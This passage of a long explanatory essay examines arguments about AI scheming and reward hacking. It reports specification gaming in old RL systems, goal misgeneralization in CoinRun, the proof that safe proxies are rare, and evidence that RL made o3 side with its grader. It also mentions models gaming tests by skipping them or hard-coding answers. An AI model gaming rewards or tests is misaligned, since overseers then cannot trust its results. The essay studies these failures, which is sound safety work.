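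Some readers defended the counting argument by saying that overfitting used to be a serious problem, and that networks avoid it today because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent it. Nobody has yet done the same for scheming, so predicting scheming now is like predicting overfitting before those methods existed. This reply is fair and makes the comparison less reassuring. But it also implies that the outcome depends on the training method, and the number of possible networks did not change when researchers solved the problem.

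Other readers distinguished two versions of Carlsmith's argument. The strict version treats every possible goal as equally likely. One respondent thought this was a really bad model of training. The looser version holds only that we should take the possibility of scheming seriously because so many goals could lead to it. The same respondent found this version stronger, but still weak evidence. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said he considered experiments the most promising source of evidence on the question.

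In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges directs the criticism at MIRI. Gyges thinks Yudkowsky makes the same mistake as creationists when he stresses how enormous the space of possible minds is, or warns about a superintelligence with randomly generated goals. Creationists sometimes argue that evolution can't be true because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins work, so chance would never find one. But evolution modifies existing proteins instead of assembling each one from scratch. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96 percent similar, so a small change to one can produce the other. Similarly, developers start with human data and existing systems and change them step by step, rather than drawing from all possible minds.

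This criticism applies only partly to Bensinger. He treats short plans as more likely than long ones, and he gives reasons why successful plans would tend to be dangerous instead of just pointing out how many there are. Gyges replies that instrumental convergence is itself a kind of structure in the space of minds, and that if MIRI accepts structure that makes AI more dangerous, it should also look for structure that could make AI safer.

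Gyges does not claim that AI is inherently safe. Developers could still go badly wrong if they misjudged how far a step had taken them, or how well they understood the system they already had. Bensinger chose whole-brain emulation as his example because inventing it would be a very long step from anything that people or current AI systems have done.

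## Does the old record show arbitrary plans?

Bensinger did not rely on the old cases, but other people cite them for the same conclusion, that a capable AI's plans will be arbitrary. The random-plan picture combines three claims, and the cases would have to support all of them:

- The stated objective and the intended one come apart when a system optimizes the stated one.
- The search has no preference for acceptable means.
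- The means it finds are spread over everything that would work.

A boat circling a lagoon is good evidence that the objective a system is trained on can differ from the one its designers intended. But it is one solution to one game, so we can't infer much from it about how widely solutions vary.

### Stronger agents, worse results

Most of the anecdotes describe a single system, which makes it hard to see what happens as optimization gets stronger. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this under controlled conditions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they defined a "true reward" that described what they wanted and one or more flawed versions of it, nine in all. They trained agents on the flawed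 rewards and measured both the flawed and true rewards the agents earned.

Some flawed rewards weighted the relevant factors wrongly, for example by counting sudden acceleration too little. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. One covered too small an area, checking speeds only near the point where cars merge.

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at some network size. In one case, the agent controlled cars that were trying to join a busy highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones kept their cars stopped on the ramp.

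A made-up example shows how a car can raise the average speed by staying on the ramp. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, traffic slows and all ten cars travel at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If it stays put, the nine travel at 30 and the tenth at 0, so the average is 27, even though the tenth car never gets onto the highway.

Pan and colleagues also varied how long agents trained, how precisely they could act and how well they could observe, and often found the same pattern. They worried most about the sudden drops, because someone who had watched only the smaller agents would have had little warning. They tested several automatic detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

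Checking in advance that a proxy correlated with the goal would not have helped much either, because in most of the cases the flawed reward and the true one had a clear positive correlation, even in fully trained agents.

We can't use these experiments to estimate how often real objectives fail, since the researchers wrote flawed rewards on purpose. What counted as failure also depended on their choice of true reward. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. That counted as worse because the true reward also included political cost. A stronger optimizer can make things worse, but it doesn't always. In one version of Riverraid, where the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks usually also got better game scores.

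### Why a safe proxy is hard to find

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse and his co-authors asked what a proxy would have to be like for optimizing it to be completely safe. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the real result worse. A proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists.

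The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would prefer the other two rooms, so this proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more to the owner than either rewarded room.

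Unfortunately, this safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare two policies:

- The robot always cleans the attic and nothing else. It earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner.
- The robot cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.8 from the proxy on average and is worth 1.2 to the owner.

Switching from the gamble to the attic raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The general argument works the same way:

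1. Suppose a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same score. Some policy must then be best on both. Otherwise, the proxy's favourite and the true reward's favourite would themselves be a pair that the two functions rank in opposite ways. Similarly, some policy must be worst on both.
2. Rescale both rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. A policy that plays the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise then scores λ on both.
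3. Take any policy that scores differently on the two scales, say 0.7 on the proxy and 0.3 on the true reward. The mixture with λ = 0.5 scores 0.5 on both. Moving from the mixture to this policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair was hackable after all.
4. Therefore every policy must have the same score on both scales, and the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

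A proxy like that leaves nothing out. The only other unhackable proxy gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless for training. This short version of the proof uses policies that toss a coin once and stick with the result. The conclusion also holds for policies that choose afresh at every step, and it still holds if we look only at policies with nearly the best proxy score. But if the robot has a finite list of policies to choose from, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

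The theorem is about whether a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never move from one policy in the pair to the other. A dishwashing robot, for example, is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change during training and then give that up to wash dishes better. The paper says that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. The proof shows that the proxy alone can't guarantee safety, but to estimate the danger we also need to know which policies training will visit.

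Later work has looked for a less demanding standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It starts with a reference policy π_ref, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if

J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

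that is, if fully optimizing the proxy leaves us worse off than not optimizing at all. Suppose the reference robot tosses a coin for each room, which is worth 1.5 points on average. A robot that optimizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy is worth at least 2, so that proxy now passes. The attic-only proxy still fails, because a robot can get full marks from it and be worth only 1. Both proxies correlate positively with the true reward, at about 0.8 and 0.6. The 2025 paper also contains a proof that, under its assumptions, correcting a proxy with feedback can rule out hacking in this weaker sense.

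Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, attribute some of the gap to the people who write or teach the reward, who often reward both what they want and what they believe will lead to it. The robot arm's bonus for grasping fits this description, because nobody wanted the brick in the air for its own sake.

So the old record supports the first claim well, and experiments and mathematics now support it too. Specified objectives do diverge from intended ones, and stronger optimization can widen the gap.

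### Loopholes that people had to close by hand

Evolution and RL select against an unacceptable solution only if it scores poorly. GenProg's tests, for example, gave an empty list the same score as a correctly sorted one.

The repairs are the best evidence that nothing else in these systems made up for this. Sims had to let his creatures settle before he measured their speed, and the DeepMind team had to measure the right part of the brick. In each case a person noticed the trick, worked out why it scored well and changed the task. Ofria had a rule to prevent the outcome he didn't want, and his organisms got round it twice. In hide-and-seek the opposing team closed some of the loopholes, but only because doing so earned it reward.

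The repairs also count against the idea that these systems preferred to cheat. Once falling towers no longer scored well, the same search produced creatures that crawled. Half of Layzell's runs produced real oscillators, even though an amplifier could also score well. Indifference between intended and unintended solutions explains both results. It is milder than ruthlessness, though it may be no safer when a harmful shortcut is available.

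The evidence from repairs is incomplete, because nobody has to repair a system that found an acceptable solution on its own. If some searches did tend towards acceptable solutions, we would mostly not hear about it. To test for such a tendency, researchers would need tasks where an acceptable and an unacceptable solution score the same and are about equally easy to reach, and would have to count how often each turned up. The old papers almost never included such a test. The repairs therefore show that nothing reliably stopped these systems from using unacceptable means, but they don't rule out some tendency towards acceptable ones.

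Murphy's Nintendo program was strongly biased towards actions a person would take, because it reused pieces of his own play, but it still paused Tetris to avoid losing.

Skalse and his co-authors draw a related conclusion from their theorem. If we treat the reward for a narrow task as a proxy for everything we care about, the two will rank at least some policies in opposite ways, so a reward for the task alone can't guarantee that the system respects the rest. They suggest that alternatives to maximizing a reward may be more promising, but caution against drawing strong conclusions because their definition is so strict.

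One of these alternatives, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, relies on the prior over plans. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites her proposal among ways of limiting optimization power. A quantilizer doesn't pick the highest-scoring action. It starts from a trusted source of actions, such as what people would do, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them. If the trusted source would produce a disaster with probability p, then

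P(disaster) ≤ p / q

If people would do something disastrous one time in a million and the system picks at random from the best 10 percent of what they would do, the risk is at most one in 100,000. An optimizer that doesn't draw on human behavior in this way has no comparable limit. The limit is only as good as the behavior the system draws on, and it weakens as the system optimizes harder by picking from a smaller top percentage.

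### How widely were the solutions spread?

If a search drew evenly from N solutions, two independent runs would find the same one with probability 1/N. With uneven probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of a match is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If two runs of a search find the same solution half the time, its results are therefore about as varied as draws from two equally likely solutions, even if millions of others would work. We can sometimes learn how concentrated a search is by running it again, without listing everything it might have found.

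The old papers contain few such repetitions, but those available suggest that runs concentrate on a few solutions. Most of the evolutionary runs in Seaquest converged on the same poor strategy, and tall bodies that scored without walking or jumping turned up in both Sims's simulator and Krcah's. Q*bert is a counterexample, since only one run in three found the blinking platforms. Solutions from different projects also resemble each other. A static tower, a program that sleeps forever and a paused game of Tetris all do almost nothing. Similarly, some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

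Many entries in the public lists are shortcuts, even though the lists favour strange cases. Still, almost any trick looks simple once someone has explained it, so measurements are better evidence here than impressions. Watson and Ficici measured the possible genomes and found that far more of them made their robots spin than made them steer gently.

A blind search favours simple solutions partly because more genomes produce them. Suppose a genome is a string of bits, and a behaviour appears whenever k particular bits have the right values, whatever the others are. A random genome then has that behaviour with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A trick that needs 5 bits appears in one genome out of 32, while a gait that needs 30 appears in about one out of a billion. Picking genomes with equal probability therefore gives behaviours very unequal chances of appearing.

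These searches also changed the genomes they already had a little at a time and kept what scored well, rather than drawing whole new genomes over and over. Suppose a solution needs two changes, each of which occurs in one copy out of a thousand. If the first change raises the score by itself, it can spread through the population before the second occurs, and the search needs a few thousand copies. If neither change helps without the other, both have to occur at once, which takes about a million copies. An excellent solution can therefore be practically out of reach because none of the steps toward it raises the score.

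Neural networks trained by gradient methods also favour some solutions over others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so that it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. Its training rewards were equally consistent with either choice, so the preference must have come from somewhere else, presumably from how such networks process images. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that a counting argument isn't valid without some discussion of the network's prior.

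The third part of the random-plan picture fits the old record badly if it means that AI samples evenly from all the plans that work. Two things limit how reassuring this is.

Bensinger weights plans by length rather than assuming an even spread, so he would also expect short solutions to dominate. A simple solution needn't be a good one. A tower that falls over, for example, is a very simple solution. The preference for simple tricks makes these systems more predictable than a random draw, but it often led them away from what their designers wanted.

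Concentration may also weaken as the search gets stronger. In the traffic task, a larger network moved from a modest solution to one the smaller networks had not found. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* mentions a similar surprise in Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, where better optimization led to a cartwheeling motion that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Even so, holding cars on a ramp to keep a highway moving is a familiar idea that cities deliberately use when they control ramps with traffic lights.

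### Most of these systems did not plan

In most of the old cases, the search took place during training or evolution, and the finished policy only turned its inputs into actions, so calling the result a plan doesn't mean that anything worked it out in advance. OpenAI's account doesn't imply that the boat considered finishing the race and decided against it, although the word "plan" suggests that it did.

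How the agent learned affects how far we can extend the record. Trial-and-error learning can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred and been followed by reward. The agent had to find the lagoon, or do some of the circling, by chance before training could make that behaviour more common. By the time anyone saw the finished behaviour, it had been rewarded many times. Bensinger's plan for whole-brain emulation would have to work without thousands of practice attempts, and a plan to disable everyone who might interfere could hardly be practised at all.

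Systems that search through a model of the world don't have this restriction. Murphy's program, the clearest example of planning in the old record, could choose a sequence of moves that it had never carried out. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did not plan, but it found tricks that worked only in a learned model, which shows the difficulty of relying on one. A planner with an inaccurate model may choose a bizarre plan that then fails, which is much less dangerous than one that succeeds.

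### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues found agents that did not pick up reward in plain view, as they should have if training had produced agents that would do anything for it. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and became good at reaching it.

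The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization. The policy's behavior on the training levels fit two possible goals, getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end, but its behavior on the new levels fit only the goal of reaching the right-hand end.

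This agent's failure differs from specification gaming because the reward was correct. Unlike the boat, which scored well by doing the wrong thing, the agent scored badly while competently doing something that nobody had rewarded for its own sake.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Its lead author is the Stuart Armstrong who collected examples on LessWrong. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 percent by bumping into it. The paper suggests that the agent did slightly better only because it had learned not to get killed or stuck. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and one of his four co-authors were at the company Aligned AI, and the paper promotes a proprietary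 method. That method raised the figure to 71.70 percent after a person had picked the right goal out of two candidates.

Because the training levels ended in a wall, Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to head for the wall or just to move right. They built levels where the agent could pass through the wall, and it went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Their training method also used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward was to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The two networks trained together on the same correct reward but learned different substitutes for it.

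When 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to handle coins anywhere.

According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent is likely to learn a substitute goal that is simpler than the real one or that comes up more often. In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agents trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. During training, nearly every key had been worth picking up because it could be used to open a chest.

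This is more evidence that training strongly favors some behaviors over others, but it is not reassuring, because an agent that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal could do more damage than one that stops working. The designer could also have given it a flawless reward and seen nothing wrong until the situation changed.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner's criticism of Bensinger's argument focused on how an AI chooses. In 2022 he had already argued, more broadly, that reward is better understood as something that changes the agent, and that what the agent ends up pursuing is a separate question. People often describe RL instead as producing agents that want reward.

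The mathematics of a simple RL method shows what he means. After an action a in state s, the algorithm changes the network's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the total reward that followed and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely in that state. Reward only determines how far to move in that direction. The network need not receive G as an input, and the formula stops running when training ends, so the agent can go on doing what it learned with no reward at all.

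Turner considers a robot that puts rubbish in a bin, and a trainer who presses a button each time it does. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, which presumably concerned rubbish and bins. Finding out about the button later wouldn't necessarily make the robot try to seize it, because training has never strengthened a tendency to go after buttons.

One objection is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. In CoinRun, for example, moving right always accompanied reward during training, and the agent learned to move right. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people mostly want things like food and love.

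He limited the argument to methods like the one above, which adjust a policy directly. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, Gwern Branwen argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The disagreement depends partly on where the search takes place. A program that predicts the reward from each possible move and picks the largest is literally aiming at reward, or at its estimate of it. Murphy's program did this with rising bytes of memory in place of reward, but the boat's policy may not have aimed at reward at all.

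The answer may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a system will game its objective, since an agent can learn to circle a lagoon whether it represents the score or just has a strong habit of turning left. The difference would show up in new situations, where an agent that pursues the score will look for new ways to raise it, while one with a habit will repeat the habit even if it earns nothing, like the CoinRun agent jumping against its wall. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes AIs that seek reward from AIs with fixed habits, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, and treats them as substantially different threats.

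Turner had reasoned that an agent early in training doesn't know what reward is, so reward can't strengthen any thoughts about it. He has since conceded he overlooked that a language model has already learned the concept from text when its RL begins. He now thinks it more likely than he did that such a model will come to pursue reward, though he still doesn't expect ordinary RL to make reward its main goal.

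Some evidence now bears on this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, worked with saved versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from an RL run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The researchers then measured

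grader gap = (how often the style appears when the grader prefers it) − (how often it appears when the other authority does)

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while comparisons between two other authorities stayed near zero. So RL seems to have made this model more responsive to what it had learned about its grader. The test can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval as a means to something else, so it doesn't refute Turner's main claim. But it is evidence against assuming that models will give reward little weight in their decisions.

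Højmark and colleagues add that a model can also game its tests out of narrow habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. The boat and the brick-flipping arm probably worked roughly this way, because nothing in their training could have given them the idea of a grader.

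## What changes when a model first learns from human text?

The boat in CoastRunners and the brick-flipping robot arm learned only from a score, whereas a language model learns from human text before its RL begins. Steven Byrnes has argued in some detail that imitating this text is why today's models mostly don't behave like the old agents.

### Two ways to become competent

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes begins by observing that random actions almost never achieve anything difficult. If an AI can found a company or develop a new science, something must explain how it finds the right actions, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

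AI systems can gain skill through consequentialist search or imitative learning. In consequentialist search, a system chooses actions because it predicts, or has found, that they lead to some outcome. RL agents and planning programs get their skill this way. In imitative learning, a system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does that. Byrnes claims that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitative learning.

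A model that learns from human text picks up people's habits along with their skills. Nothing in GenProg's search favored keeping the numbers in a list it was supposed to sort, because the tests didn't check for them. A language model that has learned from thousands of sorting programs will usually keep the numbers because programmers do, even if no test checks for this requirement, which most people would consider too obvious to write down.

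Pretrained models don't learn from people in quite the way people learn from each other. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines watching a man queue for ice cream and get it. An observer with no social instincts learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if it already wants some. A pretrained model will write about someone queueing if people queue in its training text, without needing to want anything, because its prediction of the next word is also its output.

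Byrnes cautions that the training text includes fiction and raw data dumps as well as ordinary human behaviour, and that a model may extend what it learned in ways no person would. He mentions the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made. He also notes that people lie and cut corners, so a perfect imitator would sometimes do the same.

### How much of the skill comes from people?

When a current language model writes something that forms part of a skilful plan, Byrnes says, the explanation is 99 percent that a human would write it in similar circumstances. He supports this with an example that he calls somewhat made-up. Someone asks for a difficult mathematical proof, and the chance of a correct answer rises with each stage of training. We can measure each rise in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability:

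| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After preference tuning | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining contributes about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95 percent. That is a little short of 99 percent, but the figure depends almost entirely on the first row. A random network gives all tokens roughly equal probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token text is 10⁻⁵⁰. For one particular proof of 1,000 tokens, the chance would be 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and pretraining's share would be about 99.95 percent. That share changes only slightly if we account for there being many correct proofs.

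So Byrnes could have made his percentage even higher. But most of those bits are needed just to write coherent mathematics, whether the proof is honest or fraudulent. The choice between the two may take only a few bits, and the last two stages supply about eight, which is a factor of 300. That factor would raise the frequency of a behavior from once in a thousand attempts to nearly a third of them. The example therefore makes it plausible that a model's repertoire comes mostly from people, but it doesn't show which part of it later training will bring out.

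### A penalty for leaving the pretrained model

Developers sometimes make RL stay close to the pretrained model by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives to an output y, and π(y) the probability that the new model gives to it. Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets how large the penalty for that difference is.

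*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the ideal result. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the best π satisfies

r(y) − β( log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

for some constant λ. Rearranging gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the total come to 1. The ideal result is therefore the pretrained distribution, with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the pretrained model is the prior and the reward factor is the evidence, which is the same structure as the rule for P(plan | success) at the start of this reference. The formula holds for both preference tuning and RLVR. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the only difference is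 where the reward comes from.

Physicists and control theorists knew this exponential form long before anyone tuned a language model. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces some of that history and mentions an older branch of RL in which π₀ is uniform, so every option starts out equally likely and only reward makes some more likely than others. This is the simplest form of the random-plan picture. A pretrained language model replaces the uniform prior with one learned from human text.

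The formula also shows what reward can't change. For any two outputs a and b,

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

If a and b earn the same reward, the odds of a against b stay exactly as pretraining left them. A tie therefore favours whatever people write more often, which is an advantage over the old systems, whose scores often didn't distinguish acceptable solutions from unacceptable ones, but it also preserves problems. Byrnes points out that preference tuning can't separate kind behaviour that would stay kind from kind behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, because both look the same to the person judging. He thinks the first is far more common in models today, but only because it is far more common in human text.

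In the earlier toy case, a millionfold preference for human-like plans meant that they made up 99 percent of the successful ones. If the score also rewards speed, and non-human plans are fast enough that this raises their odds by a factor of 1,000, the odds shift from about 100 to 1 in favour of human-like plans to about 10 to 1 against them. The human-like share then drops from 99 percent to about 9 percent. This takes a difference in reward of only 6.9β, because e^6.9 is about 1,000.

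A pass-or-fail check wouldn't have this effect, since all successful plans would get the same reward. The danger comes when human-like plans fail, either because the task is too hard for them or because the check wrongly rejects them. If a pass earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and β is 0.1, the probability of each passing plan relative to each failing one is multiplied by about 22,000.

Real training only approximates the formula. A plan with a prior probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never come up in a million attempts, so reward cannot strengthen it unless training first makes a more likely plan common and reaches the rare one from there. If a developer leaves out the penalty, any mixture of the top-scoring plans scores equally well on the objective. The result then depends on which of those plans the model tries, and a pretrained model will mostly try plans that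 resemble human ones.

### Does RLVR add abilities or select them?

Byrnes describes preference tuning as a "gentle thumb on the scale" that favours some pretrained patterns over others. He finds RLVR a harder case. It uses much more computing power than preference tuning, though he believes most of this goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing the network. If RLVR builds new abilities from scratch, we may learn little about the finished model from the pretrained prior.

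Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for a large k gives some idea of which problems it can solve at all. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that RLVR often raised pass@k only when k was small. With many attempts, the original model often did better than the trained one, as *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) recounts. This evidence suggests that RLVR makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, and somewhat reduces the variety of its answers.

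*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level word problems that a small model, always choosing the most likely next token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model tried each problem 64 times with some randomness. It succeeded on 23.5 percent of single attempts and solved every problem at least once, so RL had not made any of them solvable for the first time. The researchers also found that much of the early improvement in their experiments came from learning the required answer format. When they trained for 2,000 more steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30 to 41 percent, so long training seems to have added some real skill.

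*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, reports a similar crossover in a single run, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that RL finds "essentially no problems" the model couldn't already solve. One run is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the drop in pass@64 may be due to a single problem, since the two figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30.

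One reason to expect selection is that RLVR has nothing to strengthen if every attempt at a problem fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around this. A teacher gives a little guidance on a few problems just beyond the model's reach, so that some attempts succeed and ordinary RL can take over. This method raised pass@256 more consistently than plain RLVR did.

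Other experiments suggest that plain RLVR can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training as well as the average. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 of its initial attempts became solvable. A larger number went from solvable to unsolvable, which hid the gain in the overall score. However, "unsolvable" here only means that the model failed 256 times, and a problem that it solves once in a thousand tries has a 77 percent chance of meeting that definition.

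*Ring-Zero* (2026) covers a much larger model, with about a trillion parameters, and measures success over up to 1,024 attempts. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. But they describe the discoveries as patterns that had been dormant since pretraining, so discovery here is closer to selection than the word suggests.

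The two sides may partly be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes a model better at simple steps, and that this makes possible long chains of steps that the original model never produced. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the chain about once in a million attempts, so any practical test would record no successes. If training raises each step to 95 percent, the model completes the chain 36 percent of the time, so it can now solve a problem it effectively couldn't solve before, without having learned a new step.

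Evidence from inside the networks is mixed as well:

- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed which answers a model gave, but not how the model internally represented errors in arithmetic.
- In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's numbers moved in nearly straight lines during training, which the researchers read as a sign that RLVR amplifies patterns from its earliest stages and doesn't search for new ones.
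- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role at first and a clear one by the end. Most of the features that RLVR strengthened had been there from the start.

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved but describes a rough consensus that RL selects among existing behaviours on problems the model can already solve, and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That seems a fair reading. It implies that Byrnes's picture of selection is mostly right for ordinary problems and least reliable for the hardest ones, which are the subject of Bensinger's argument.

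Nearly all of this research is about mathematics, and it measures whether a model reaches the right answer, not whether a person would have reached it the same way. Selection alone can't guarantee human-like plans, because a pretrained model produces some text that no person would write, and RL could select that text. Building up long chains doesn't guarantee them either, because a plan made entirely of familiar steps can still be one that nobody has thought of.

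The balance could also shift as developers do more RL. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay objected that RL makes up a growing part of training, so papers about earlier models may not stay relevant for long. Byrnes had already conceded in 2025 that his rule of thumb might stop being true if RLVR grew enough, and said people should then worry more about deception. Neither gave a figure for RL's share of training.

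### Predicting people and being like them

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that it is a mistake to call these models imitators, because predicting what people write is harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list could pick the primes first and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, a writer can make a mistake without realizing it, but a model needs an accurate enough picture of the writer to predict that mistake.

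Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a character's errors without being as error-prone as the character. He concludes that it would be surprising if the model ended up thinking like humans, because its task is different from being human and harder. Bensinger makes much the same point with his comparison to modelling clouds.

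Commenters mostly accepted that prediction isn't limited to human ability, but several thought the rest of the argument went too far. One pointed out that training a model on a prediction task doesn't necessarily make the finished model a predictor in any deeper sense. Another thought the comparison between a task and "being an actual human" was confused, because a person's ability isn't a task.

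In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes replies that Yudkowsky has human prediction in mind. A person can expect something and then separately decide what to do about it, depending on what they want. A pretrained model outputs its prediction directly, with no separate decision.

The mathematics of the training loss supports Byrnes on this point. If people write text with probabilities p and the model predicts it with probabilities q, the average loss is

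loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The loss is lowest when q equals p. A perfect predictor that samples from its own predictions would therefore write exactly as people do, however strange its inner workings. Yudkowsky's argument gives us good reason not to infer human thinking from human-like text. But it doesn't give us a reason to expect alien plans in situations that human text covers well. In unfamiliar situations, or after a lot of further training, the inner workings could matter a great deal, because the text no longer settles what the model will do.

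### A character learned from text

A more optimistic view is that further training mostly selects a character, and that this character stays recognisably human. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out this view and credits it to many earlier writers. To predict stories, speeches and arguments, a model has to learn the behaviour of many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, which the paper calls the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character.

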